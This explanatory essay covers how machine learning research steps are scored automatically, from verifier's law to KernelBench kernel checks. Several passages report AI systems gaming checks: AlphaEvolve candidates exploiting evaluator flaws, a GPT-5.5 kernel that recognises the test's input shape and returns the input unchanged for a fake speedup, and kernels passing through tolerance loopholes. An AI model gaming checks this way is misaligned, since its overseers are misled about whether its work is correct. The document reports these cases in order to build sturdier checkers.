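# Which steps of machine learning research can be checked automatically?

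## What are the steps of machine learning research, and what does it mean to check one automatically?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The result is called a model. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, predict text. Machine learning research is the work of finding better models and better ways to train them. Some of that work produces results that another program can score quickly, such as code that has to run faster. Other parts, above all choosing what to study, have so far relied on people's judgment. The difference matters because AI companies now give a growing share of the work to their own models, and a program that can score a piece of work can also help train a model to produce it.

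### A small project from start to finish

Take a team that wants its next language model to be as good as the last one for less money. During training, the model processes text in pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and at each position gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how far off those predictions are. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

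where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gives the right token a chance of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the loss falls. One such process from start to finish is a training run, and the calculation it uses up is its compute, which the team pays for in hours on graphics chips. Suppose the present recipe needs 1,000 chip-hours to reach a loss of 3.0, and the team would like to get there in 800.

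The team is trying to improve what economists call algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a drop from 1,000 hours to 800 is a gain of 25%. One of the paper's measures, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2 (a model OpenAI released in 2019), is almost the same as the team's. The paper estimates that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

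The team begins by *choosing the question*. It could have tried to improve the data, make the model cheaper to run once deployed, or reduce the model's false statements, but it chooses to reduce training compute. The only output of this step is a sentence stating a target. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the judgment of which questions, experiments and next steps are worth the effort.

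Then someone *proposes a change to the architecture*, which is the arrangement of calculations inside the model. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, an operation called attention lets each token draw on all the tokens before it, and the computation this takes climbs steeply as texts get longer. The proposed change is to have each token draw on only the last few hundred tokens in most of the model's layers.

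*Designing the experiment* turns the idea into a test it could fail. The team decides to train the old and new architectures on the same data, using small models because full-size runs cost too much. The small model's loss then serves as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one the team cares about. If the proposal has two parts, say a shorter window and a new way of marking each token's position, the team plans an ablation, an experiment that removes one part to see what that part contributes. The team also plans to repeat each run with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses, so a gain smaller than that spread may be luck. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports noisy scores in an automated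 search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers reduced the noise by running several seeds for each candidate.

The next step is *writing and debugging code*, where many projects go wrong without obvious signs. For example, a misplaced index in the new attention code can let the model see the token it is supposed to predict, but the code still runs and the loss looks good.

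Correct code may still be slow. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. The new attention pattern needs less arithmetic in theory, but the existing kernel suits the old pattern. *Speeding up kernels* means writing a version that returns the same numbers in less time.

*Tuning hyperparameters* means searching for good values for the settings that the team fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the parameters. Settings that suited the old architecture may not suit the new one, so a fair comparison requires tuning both. People tend to do this more thoroughly for the design they hope will win.

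The last step is *interpreting the result*. The new recipe reaches a loss of 3.0 in 800 hours. The saving might come from the shorter window, the kernel, or the extra care taken with the learning rate. Whether it would persist in a model a hundred times larger is a question known as scale transfer. Models with equal loss may not be equally useful, so the team also runs the new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and perhaps finds that it now does worse on long documents. This step produces a claim about the world and a decision about what to do next.

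Real projects return to earlier steps and skip others. A close real counterpart is "autoresearch", which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described in a 2026 post. Karpathy chose the question himself. According to Fortune (2026), he set an AI agent (a language model that acts in a loop with tools) to improve the training of a small language model, and it ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes.

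Machine learning research can be divided into more or fewer than seven steps. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses two categories. Engineering covers code, infrastructure and the supervision of training, while research covers deciding what to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists over sixty tasks in six categories. Much of that list, such as watching a large run for faults or keeping a cluster of chips healthy, doesn't apply to the small example. Epoch AI sensibly splits a task whenever its parts could plausibly become automatic at very different times. By that rule, kernels should be a separate step from other code, and tuning should be separate from architecture.

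### Who or what gives the verdict

An automatic check is a procedure that scores a piece of work without a human judging that piece. The program that does the scoring is the checker, and its score or pass/fail decision is the verdict. People still decide what the check measures, but they do so once, in advance, for all the work it will score. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Staff set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, so nobody has to read an attempt to score it.

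In the cleanest case, a program decides whether a result passes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a rule-based grader for mathematics problems. The grader extracts the final answer from a marked box, rounds it where needed and tests whether it equals the known answer, using an algebra library to parse the expressions. For the team's kernel, a program can compare outputs and measure the running time.

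An automatic check can give the wrong verdict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this problem in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If the tests are sound, passing them is necessary for the code to be correct but not sufficient, because the code may still be wrong on an input nobody thought to test. The team's misplaced index could go undetected this way.

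When no rule can capture what good work looks like, a language model can grade the work, often against a written list of criteria. This is called rubric grading. Anthropic uses a Claude model to decide whether a coding session succeeded. In another of its tests, one Claude model proposes the next step in a research session that had gone off course, and a second Claude, which has seen how the session ended, judges whether the proposal is better than what the human researcher did. These checks are automatic by the definition above, because no person judges the individual piece of work, but they are much weaker than a timer because the verdict is only as reliable as the grading model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a verifier, which comes with a guarantee that what it accepts is correct, from a judge, which is a learned or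 prompted grader with no such guarantee. It ranks ordinary unit tests between the two.

A grading model can also look for errors in a solution without judging whether the solution is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* uses a language model this way, on the grounds that pointing to one specific mistake is a weaker claim than certifying that there are none.

The remaining case is a human judge, such as a colleague who reads the experimental plan, a conference reviewer, or a manager who decides which of two projects gets the chips. Many steps use all three kinds of judge. For example, a program may discard the kernels that return wrong numbers, a language model may comment on the readability of the rest, and an engineer may then choose one to merge.

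### Two uses of a cheap check

A check that costs little per verdict can do more than save a reviewer's time. It can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes attempts and the training procedure makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, sorts the methods for refining a language model by their source of feedback. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning works against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists areas where a program can serve: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. It also gives the quantity that training tries to make as large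 as possible, which in slightly simplified notation is

E[ verify(y, y\*) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average verdict on the model's answers y, given the known solutions y\*. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. KL measures the distance between the trained model's distribution over answers and that of a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

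The model attempts each problem several times. Suppose it writes eight versions of a function and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest form of the method, each version's weight is its score minus this average, so passing versions get +0.75 and failing ones get −0.25. The update then makes the passing versions more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training this way therefore requires a great many verdicts on problems the model can already solve some of the time, and people could not supply them fast enough.

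A company may combine different sources of reward when training a model, as DeepSeek did. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover DeepSeek's model, the company used only rule-based rewards to train reasoning because it feared the model would learn to exploit learned reward models. It added learned rewards later for helpfulness and safety, where rules were not adequate.

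A check can also select among many candidates while the system is running, without any training. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 50, this is 92%. A system can therefore succeed most of the time even if its model usually fails, provided that a reliable check can pick out a successful attempt.

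AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs a longer search on the same principle. It keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the high scorers become the starting points for the next round (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The user supplies a description of the goal, a starting program and an evaluation function, which the system calls on every candidate it generates (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). Some candidates raise their score by exploiting flaws in that function, for instance by returning a type of value it was not written to handle. Researchers call this gaming the check, or reward hacking, and it is as much a hazard in training as in search.

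Training changes the model, and the change helps on new problems to the extent that it generalizes. Selection doesn't change the model, so the team has to repeat the search for each new problem. The same score can be used for both, as Chen and colleagues point out, and several systems do this.

### What depends on the sorting

Forecasts of AI progress increasingly depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the research that produces better AI systems. The strength of that loop depends on which research steps people can hand over to AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where training requires two processes, and AI helps improve only the second. The compute used by the two processes adds up, so overall efficiency A obeys 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. In their example, each process takes 500 of the 1,000 chip-hours. If AI cuts the second process to 50 hours, the total falls to 550,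 a gain of about 1.8 times. Even if AI cuts it to zero, the total is still 500 hours, so the gain cannot exceed 2 times. Cunningham's team calls this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where verification takes few resources, as in optimizing inference (the running of a finished model), and less where it takes many, as with architectures. They base this expectation on first principles and have not measured it.

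The same logic applies to people's time. Anthropic grants that human judgment in setting directions may remain a bottleneck, but argues that progress would still compound because direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. If everything else became instantaneous, research could go at most 20 times faster if direction-setting is 5% of the work, and at most 2.5 times faster if it is 40%. Much of the disagreement about how far automation can advance AI is therefore about how much of the work people must still do themselves, which is hard to estimate without first listing the steps.

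Epoch AI makes the related complaint that existing forecasts rely on whatever is easy to measure, such as compute or benchmark scores. A list of tasks would at least show which parts of the job a rising score covers. However, Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, and a list based on human workflows would miss those.

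## By what properties can a step's checkability be rated?

Sorting the steps requires comparing how well an automatic check works on each. The usual starting point is that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, which Jason Wei calls the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

### Easier, about equal, harder

A Sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many digits, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Wei gives two larger examples. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, can require searching hundreds of websites, but checking a proposed answer against the question's conditions takes far less work.

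Other tasks take about as long to verify as to solve. Wei's examples include checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers and checking that someone else's data-processing code works. Some tasks take longer to verify than to solve. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take more time than writing it did. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. In much of machine learning research, ideas also take far longer to test than to propose. For example, testing whether an architecture will be better at a hundred times the size requires a very expensive training run.

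Computer scientists formalize the Sudoku case with the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a program can check in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes to find one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) places such tasks between those that are easy to do and those with no efficient verifier.

The asymmetry also appears when language models do the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how accurately models solve tasks with how accurately they grade solutions. Grading was more accurate relative to solving on Sudoku, a logic problem called 3SAT and two sets of mathematics questions than on the other tasks. The paper names matrix multiplication as a task where checking is no easier than solving, which is true if the grader recomputes the product. But a program can test whether A·B = C with a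 faster method, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. It draws a random vector v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. For n-by-n matrices this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of the n³ of the ordinary method, and in exact arithmetic each repetition catches a wrong C at least half the time. The work needed for verification therefore depends partly on which checks people have invented, and Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can reduce it a great deal.

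The gap between the effort of answering and the effort of checking also varies within one kind of task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models needed to answer search questions and to check proposed answers. Checking took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder.

### Verifier's law

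Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A stronger clause adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks "verifiable" down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a verdict takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many verdicts can run at the same time.
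4. Low noise: the score correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the score ranks solutions by how good they are, where a pass/fail verdict would only split them in two.

A step can have one of these properties without another. A specialist may need ten seconds to judge a paragraph but can judge only one at a time, so the check is fast but doesn't scale. A test that trains a small model for a day is slow, but a company with enough chips can run a thousand of them at once. The lack of an objectively correct answer also limits how much a better program can help. If 70% of qualified judges call a plan good and 30% call it bad, a checker that always returns the same verdict on that plan must disagree with at least 30% of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves more generally that no deterministic checker can be perfectly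 accurate where people disagree about the answer.

The law has a plausible mechanism. Fast, parallel verdicts allow more training updates, and accurate, finely graded verdicts put more information into each update. Karpathy gave a similar list in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes: the task should be resettable (a new attempt can start from the beginning), efficient (many attempts are practical), and rewardable. The first condition isn't in Wei's list, but it matters for research because a team that can easily restart a training script still can't restart a two-year project with the same people knowing only what they knew at the start.

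Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the mechanism. Wei observes that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But even if AI had improved at the same rate on every kind of task, checkable or not, it would still have solved one benchmark after another, because researchers build benchmarks out of tasks they can score. Wei nearly concedes this by remarking that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists "easy to grade" as part of the standard recipe for a reasoning benchmark, along with text-only tasks that experts can finish in a few hours. *Benchmarking real work*, an essay on how to measure AI agents, argues that scores on long benchmark tasks may overstate how well agents would do on long projects in general, because long projects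 contain more tasks that are hard to grade, and such tasks rarely get into benchmarks.

What laboratories choose to train on is also a confound. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarizes a talk in which Karpathy attributes models' uneven abilities partly to this choice. The example is the jump in chess skill between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program could check chess moves equally easily before and after the jump, so a change in checkability can't explain it. A defender of the law could reply that laboratories choose tasks because they are checkable. That is probably true of much of their training, but it would make the law partly about companies' priorities.

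The stronger clause is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program could check. If AI fails to solve one of them for twenty years, the problem may be impossible. A fairer test would match tasks for difficulty, vary how checkable they are, and have people grade the hard-to-check ones. *Benchmarking real work* proposes a way to get such grades quickly. Engineers record the state of a project before they do a task, and an agent later attempts the same task from that state. Because the engineers have just done the work themselves, they can judge the result in perhaps 5% of the time it took to make the task. So far the essay's only evidence is an impression, which it calls anecdotal, that models do worse on manually graded tasks. The modest reading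 of the law, that a quick and accurate check makes training much more practical, seems safe, but nobody has measured the proportionality that the law claims.

### Two properties that research adds

For many of the tasks in Wei's essay, such as solving a Sudoku, a correct answer is the whole goal. A research team usually scores a proxy, such as a small model's loss, so it also has to consider validity, meaning how well the score tracks what the team cares about.

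Wei's fourth property, read literally, includes whether a score measures the right thing, since it concerns correlation with solution quality. But it combines two faults that need different remedies. A team can average several runs if the same recipe gets a different score each time, but if the score measures the wrong thing, averaging only measures the wrong thing more precisely. It is therefore more useful to reserve "noise" for the variation between repeated scorings of the same work, and "validity" for the relation between their average and the team's goal.

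Psychologists developed the theory of validity for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language model benchmarks and distinguishes several kinds of validity. One is content validity, which is whether a test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. The small model's loss would have low content validity if the team needs a model that handles long documents and its training texts are mostly short. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured a validity gap in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source projects and the projects' tests decide whether a repair passes. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing repairs, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The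 agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure describes the benchmark score and does not set an upper limit on what agents can do.

The seventh property is resistance to gaming, which means that the score still tracks quality once a model or a search optimizes for it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) makes robustness under optimization one of three requirements in its definition of a verifier. This property differs from low noise because a model may learn to trigger an error even if the checker makes few of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded a single keyword and training on its verdicts reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

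### Checking the answer and checking the specification

A specification states what counts as a good result. An automatic check compares an answer with the specification but doesn't test whether the specification is the right one. Even the strictest checkers have this limit. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics so that a program can verify every step of a proof. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean's core certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author intended. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including formal statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

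Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, makes the related point that two people are very unlikely to write the same tests for the same ordinary software system. In Wei's Instagram example, how hard the site is to check likewise depends on the specification. A layperson can confirm that pages load and photographs appear. But "working" also includes keeping private messages private, which is very hard to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits* uses proving code free of security holes as its example of something much harder to verify than to write.

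A task may be hard to grade because its goal is unclear, or because the goal is clear but its achievement is hard to confirm. *Benchmarking real work* also separates these two reasons. "Does this recipe still save compute at a hundred times the size?" has a clear goal, and answering it requires only an expensive run. "Is this an important question?" lacks an agreed specification, which more compute would not provide.

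### How much a noisy score costs

The cost of an imperfect score is easiest to work out for selection, where a search keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. Suppose that score and true quality each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1) and have correlation r. Then for every candidate

quality = r · score + √(1 − r²) · luck

where luck is another standard normal variable, independent of the score. The search selects on score alone, so the luck of the winner is 0 on average. This leaves the result that Reddy M and Karmakar prove:

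E[quality of the top scorer] = r · E[highest of n scores]

The expected maximum has no simple formula, but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives close approximations. For n = 100, a perfect score would find a candidate about 2.51 standard deviations better than average. With r = 0.9 the expected quality is 2.26, and with r = 0.3 it is 0.75. If the candidates are training recipes whose true savings have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the check with r = 0.9 finds one that saves about 4.5 points more than the average recipe, and the check with r = 0.3 finds one that saves 1.5 points more.

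Adding candidates makes up for a poor score only very slowly. The expected maximum of 10,000 draws is about 3.85, so a search through 10,000 candidates with r = 0.3 reaches 1.15. With r = 0.9, a search through seven candidates exceeds that. For very large searches, Reddy M and Karmakar show that an imperfect score needs n^(1/r²) candidates to match a perfect score with n, but they warn that this formula exaggerates the penalty by up to 24 times for small searches.

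In Gwern's simulations, the correlation r between score and true quality has to be about 0.91 before the top scorer out of 100 candidates has an even chance of being the best. A check with r = 0.9 will therefore miss the best candidate more often than not, but the one it picks is usually nearly as good.

The gain also depends on how much the candidates vary in quality. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) derives the gain for a score that equals true quality plus random error. It is proportional to σ²/√(σ² + τ²), where σ is the standard deviation of quality and τ is that of the error. With τ = 1, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises this factor from 0.71 to 1.79. The same check is therefore more useful on a varied set of ideas than on near-copies of one idea.

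The formula also shows why noise and validity need separate ratings. Suppose that differences between random seeds account for half the variance in the team's scores, and that the average over very many seeds would correlate at 0.8 with what the team cares about. One run per candidate gives r = 0.8 · √0.5, or 0.57. Averaging four seeds raises r to 0.72, but no number of seeds can raise it above 0.8. Repeats also leave fewer runs for new candidates. With 100 runs in total, trying 25 candidates on four seeds each gives an expected quality of 1.41, about the same as the 1.42 from trying 100 candidates once each.

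These results assume bell curves, and selection with real scores can do better or worse than the model implies. In a test with small synthetic programs, Reddy M and Karmakar measured a correlation of about 0.50, yet selection among 4,096 candidates achieved only 0.32 of what a perfect score would have. Language models that graded real code had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 0.74 among 32 candidates. Selection depends on how a check ranks the best candidates, and a correlation over all candidates can be a poor measure of that. In the model, a larger search also never does harm as long as r is positive, but in the smallest of their test settings, the true quality of the winner peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell. Resistance to gaming therefore needs a rating separate from r.

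Noise in a checker's verdicts can slow training or make it fail. In a simple model that Gupta and Joshi describe, the learning signal is multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, where a is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and b is the share of right answers it rejects. If the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2, so learning should be slow but still go in the right direction. In one experiment of this kind, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct verdicts. A Llama model, however, collapsed when only 30% of verdicts were reversed, although at that level learning should only have been slow. The amount of noise that training can tolerate evidently depends on the model as well as the checker.

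### Two extremes

The seven properties apply to a step paired with a particular check. The obvious check for kernel speed is to time the kernel and compare outputs. Choosing a research direction has no obvious check, so the table includes ratings for two candidates: a language model that ranks written proposals, and the project's eventual outcome. All the ratings are rough judgments.

| Property | Kernel speed, by timer | Direction, by a model ranking proposals | Direction, by the project's outcome |
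|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Strong: the same numbers sooner is better | Weak: experts disagree about proposals | Partial: results settle some disputes |
| Speed | Strong: seconds to minutes | Strong: seconds | Weak: months or years |
| Scalability | Strong: one chip per timing | Strong | Weak: one project per verdict |
| Low noise | Strong: repeated timings vary little | Partial: wording can change the ranking | Weak: luck and execution affect the result |
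| Continuous reward | Strong: running time is a number | Partial: a rough ranking | Partial: a rough ranking |
| Validity | Strong for the chip and input sizes timed | Unknown until someone compares it with outcomes | Strong, given enough time |
| Resistance to gaming | Partial: code can exploit the timing set-up | Weak: persuasive writing can raise the score | Partial: real results are hard to fake |

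Another advantage of kernel speed is that running time has no natural top score, and Epoch AI expects benchmarks of this kind to stay useful after AI has passed the human baseline. For research directions, *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that the feedback loops are too long for tricks with language model judges to work, since even peer review often can't establish how much an idea will matter. In the table's terms, the outcome is valid but too slow to train on, while nobody knows whether the ranking model, which is fast enough, is valid. A single "hard to verify" label for both columns would hide this difference.

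*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* similarly objects to that label because it groups together tasks with little in common. A reader's comment on the essay predicts that tasks that are merely expensive to verify will be automated much sooner than the other kinds. That seems likely, because money can buy more chips and more repeats, which improve scalability and reduce noise, but it can't make experts agree.

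Adding the seven ratings into one total would bring back the same problem. A timer that measured the wrong workload would still get the highest ratings for speed, scale and noise, so its total would look good even though its verdicts were useless. Different uses of a check also have different requirements. Training needs thousands of fast verdicts that a model can't learn to exploit, while a team choosing among five finalists can wait a week for each verdict if it is valid.

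A step's profile can also change as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* had twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper, and scored each attempt as pass or fail and by how many of 14 requirements it met. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so on the pass/fail score the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The essay argues that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023, because the attempts were so poor that a checker would have found almost no difference between them. The test covered only one task, with three attempts per model, and the later models may have seen more code based on the paper during training. Still, the same 14 requirements would have been nearly useless as a training signal in 2023.

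## How are kernels, compilers and training speed scored, and what do the scores miss?

A program can score a kernel by checking that it returns the right numbers and then timing it. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 tasks that much of the later work uses or amends. Of these tasks, 100 involve a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, 100 involve a short sequence of operations, and 50 involve a complete model architecture. For each task, a language model receives reference code in PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers write their models, and must write a faster replacement that gives the same results.

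### The check, step by step

The checker does the following for each replacement:

1. It fills the input arrays with random numbers. The task fixes their shape, meaning the number of rows, columns and so on.
2. It runs the reference and the replacement on the same input and compares the outputs number by number.
3. It repeats this for five inputs in all.
4. It runs each version three times to warm up the chip, times another 100 runs, and takes the average.
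5. It divides the reference's time by the replacement's. A speedup of 2 means twice as fast.

The comparison in step 2 needs a tolerance. Chips store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because the format has no room for the extra 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. Fast kernels often split a sum into parts that run side by side, which changes the order, so a checker that demanded identical digits would reject many good ones. KernelBench accepts a new output y′ in place of the reference output y if

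|y − y′| ≤ τ + τ · |y′|

where τ is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

The benchmark's measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the replacement is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. If a model writes correct replacements for 150 of the 250 tasks and 100 of those run faster than the PyTorch reference, its fast₀ is 60% and its fast₁ is 40%.

### Where a wrong kernel can pass

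Five random inputs are enough to catch most ordinary mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues tested a sample of 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. The 50 that had passed all five tests also passed all 100, and the 19 that had returned wrong values failed every time.

More draws don't help, however, if the kernel is wrong only on inputs that the generator never produces. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, give an example with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. A kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether its input had the test's shape and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed, with a 374-fold speedup. Zhang's team now also tests each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negated inputs expose the most faults. The team deliberately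 doesn't vary the shapes, because writing a kernel for one known shape is a normal way to make it fast. Anyone whose inputs vary in shape, such as texts of different lengths, would have to test other shapes separately.

The tolerance can also let wrong kernels through. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an output of all zeros would pass 4 of 60 single-operation tasks at 16-bit precision. One of these is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The test rows have 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025, far below the tolerance of 0.01. One kernel that filled in only 0.3% of its output scored a 283-fold speedup, and the researchers investigated it only because no chip could move the data that fast. Another kernel produced rows that added up to 384 instead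 of 1, but its 1.74-fold speedup was believable, and for two days they thought it was their best result. They propose measuring the error relative to the size of the output and testing known properties, such as whether the rows add up to 1.

Even in less extreme cases, the tolerance determines how much precision a kernel may give up for speed. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened it from 0.01 to 0.0001 to match production requirements and raised the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. No single tolerance suits every purpose, because an error that is harmless in a finished model's answers may build up over thousands of training steps.

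Timings can also be wrong. On a fast chip, many of the original KernelBench tasks finished within microseconds, and at that scale launching a kernel can take longer than running it. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, therefore enlarged the arrays, which lengthened the ReLU task from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Agarwal and colleagues once wrote a timing loop that let the chip idle between runs. The chip's clock slowed down, and they wrongly withdrew a real speedup. Three other speedups they had recorded disappeared when carefully timed again.

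Arithmetic can show that a reported time is impossible. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100 chip, which takes 2 · 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip's peak rate is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, which is less, so the calculation sets the limit. A kernel that appears to finish in 0.1 milliseconds must have skipped some of the work.

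A program can also pass by calling an existing library routine instead of its own kernel. *KernelGenBench* (2026) catches this by running the program a second time with the kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output stays the same, the original kernel didn't contribute to it.

A speedup measured on one chip may not hold on another. Kernels from DeepSeek-R1 ran faster than PyTorch on 36% of the sequence tasks on an Nvidia L40S and on 47% on an Nvidia A10G.

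### Tests and proofs

A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip and often rearranges it to run faster. As with a kernel, the scorer has to check that the new version still does what the old one did. A proof of equivalence, unlike a set of tests, covers every input. The ReLU kernel could not have been proved equivalent, because its shortcut gives the wrong answer on negative numbers.

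No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such a procedure would also have to decide whether each program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in general. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code allows. Kernels should be easier to write proofs about than most software, since they tend to have few branches.

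Rounding makes such proofs harder for kernels, though. Two kernels usually can't be proved to return identical digits because their digits differ, as with the reordered sum above. One alternative is to prove that the kernels would agree if numbers had unlimited digits, and then to bound the rounding error separately. Someone must still decide how much error is acceptable. A proof of equivalence also doesn't show how fast a kernel runs, so its speed must still be timed.

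### What models score, and against what

When KernelBench appeared in February 2025, the best models wrote a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of its tasks. By mid-2026, correctness was much less of an obstacle. Zhang's team found that GPT-5.5, with five attempts per task and no chance to run its code, produced a correct kernel for 98.4% of the tasks. Its kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the standard protocol but 0.88 times under the team's stricter one.

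Most of that drop came from changing the PyTorch reference. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called TF32, which makes 32-bit matrix multiplication much faster by dropping some digits. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench timed PyTorch with the mode off. A generated kernel that did little more than switch it on therefore looked like a large improvement. On the sequence tasks, turning it on for PyTorch too cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs cut it to 0.85.

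Although its average was below 1, GPT-5.5 beat the faster reference on 53% of the tasks, and a team with a reliable timer would keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. The model averaged 1.63 on the sequence tasks with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch already uses the chip's fast circuits. Agarwal and colleagues found similar results with the newer GPT-5.6 on single operations at 16-bit precision. It wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 tasks. Independent verification confirmed that 22 of the kernels were faster than the best of three PyTorch baselines, with a median speedup of 1.235.

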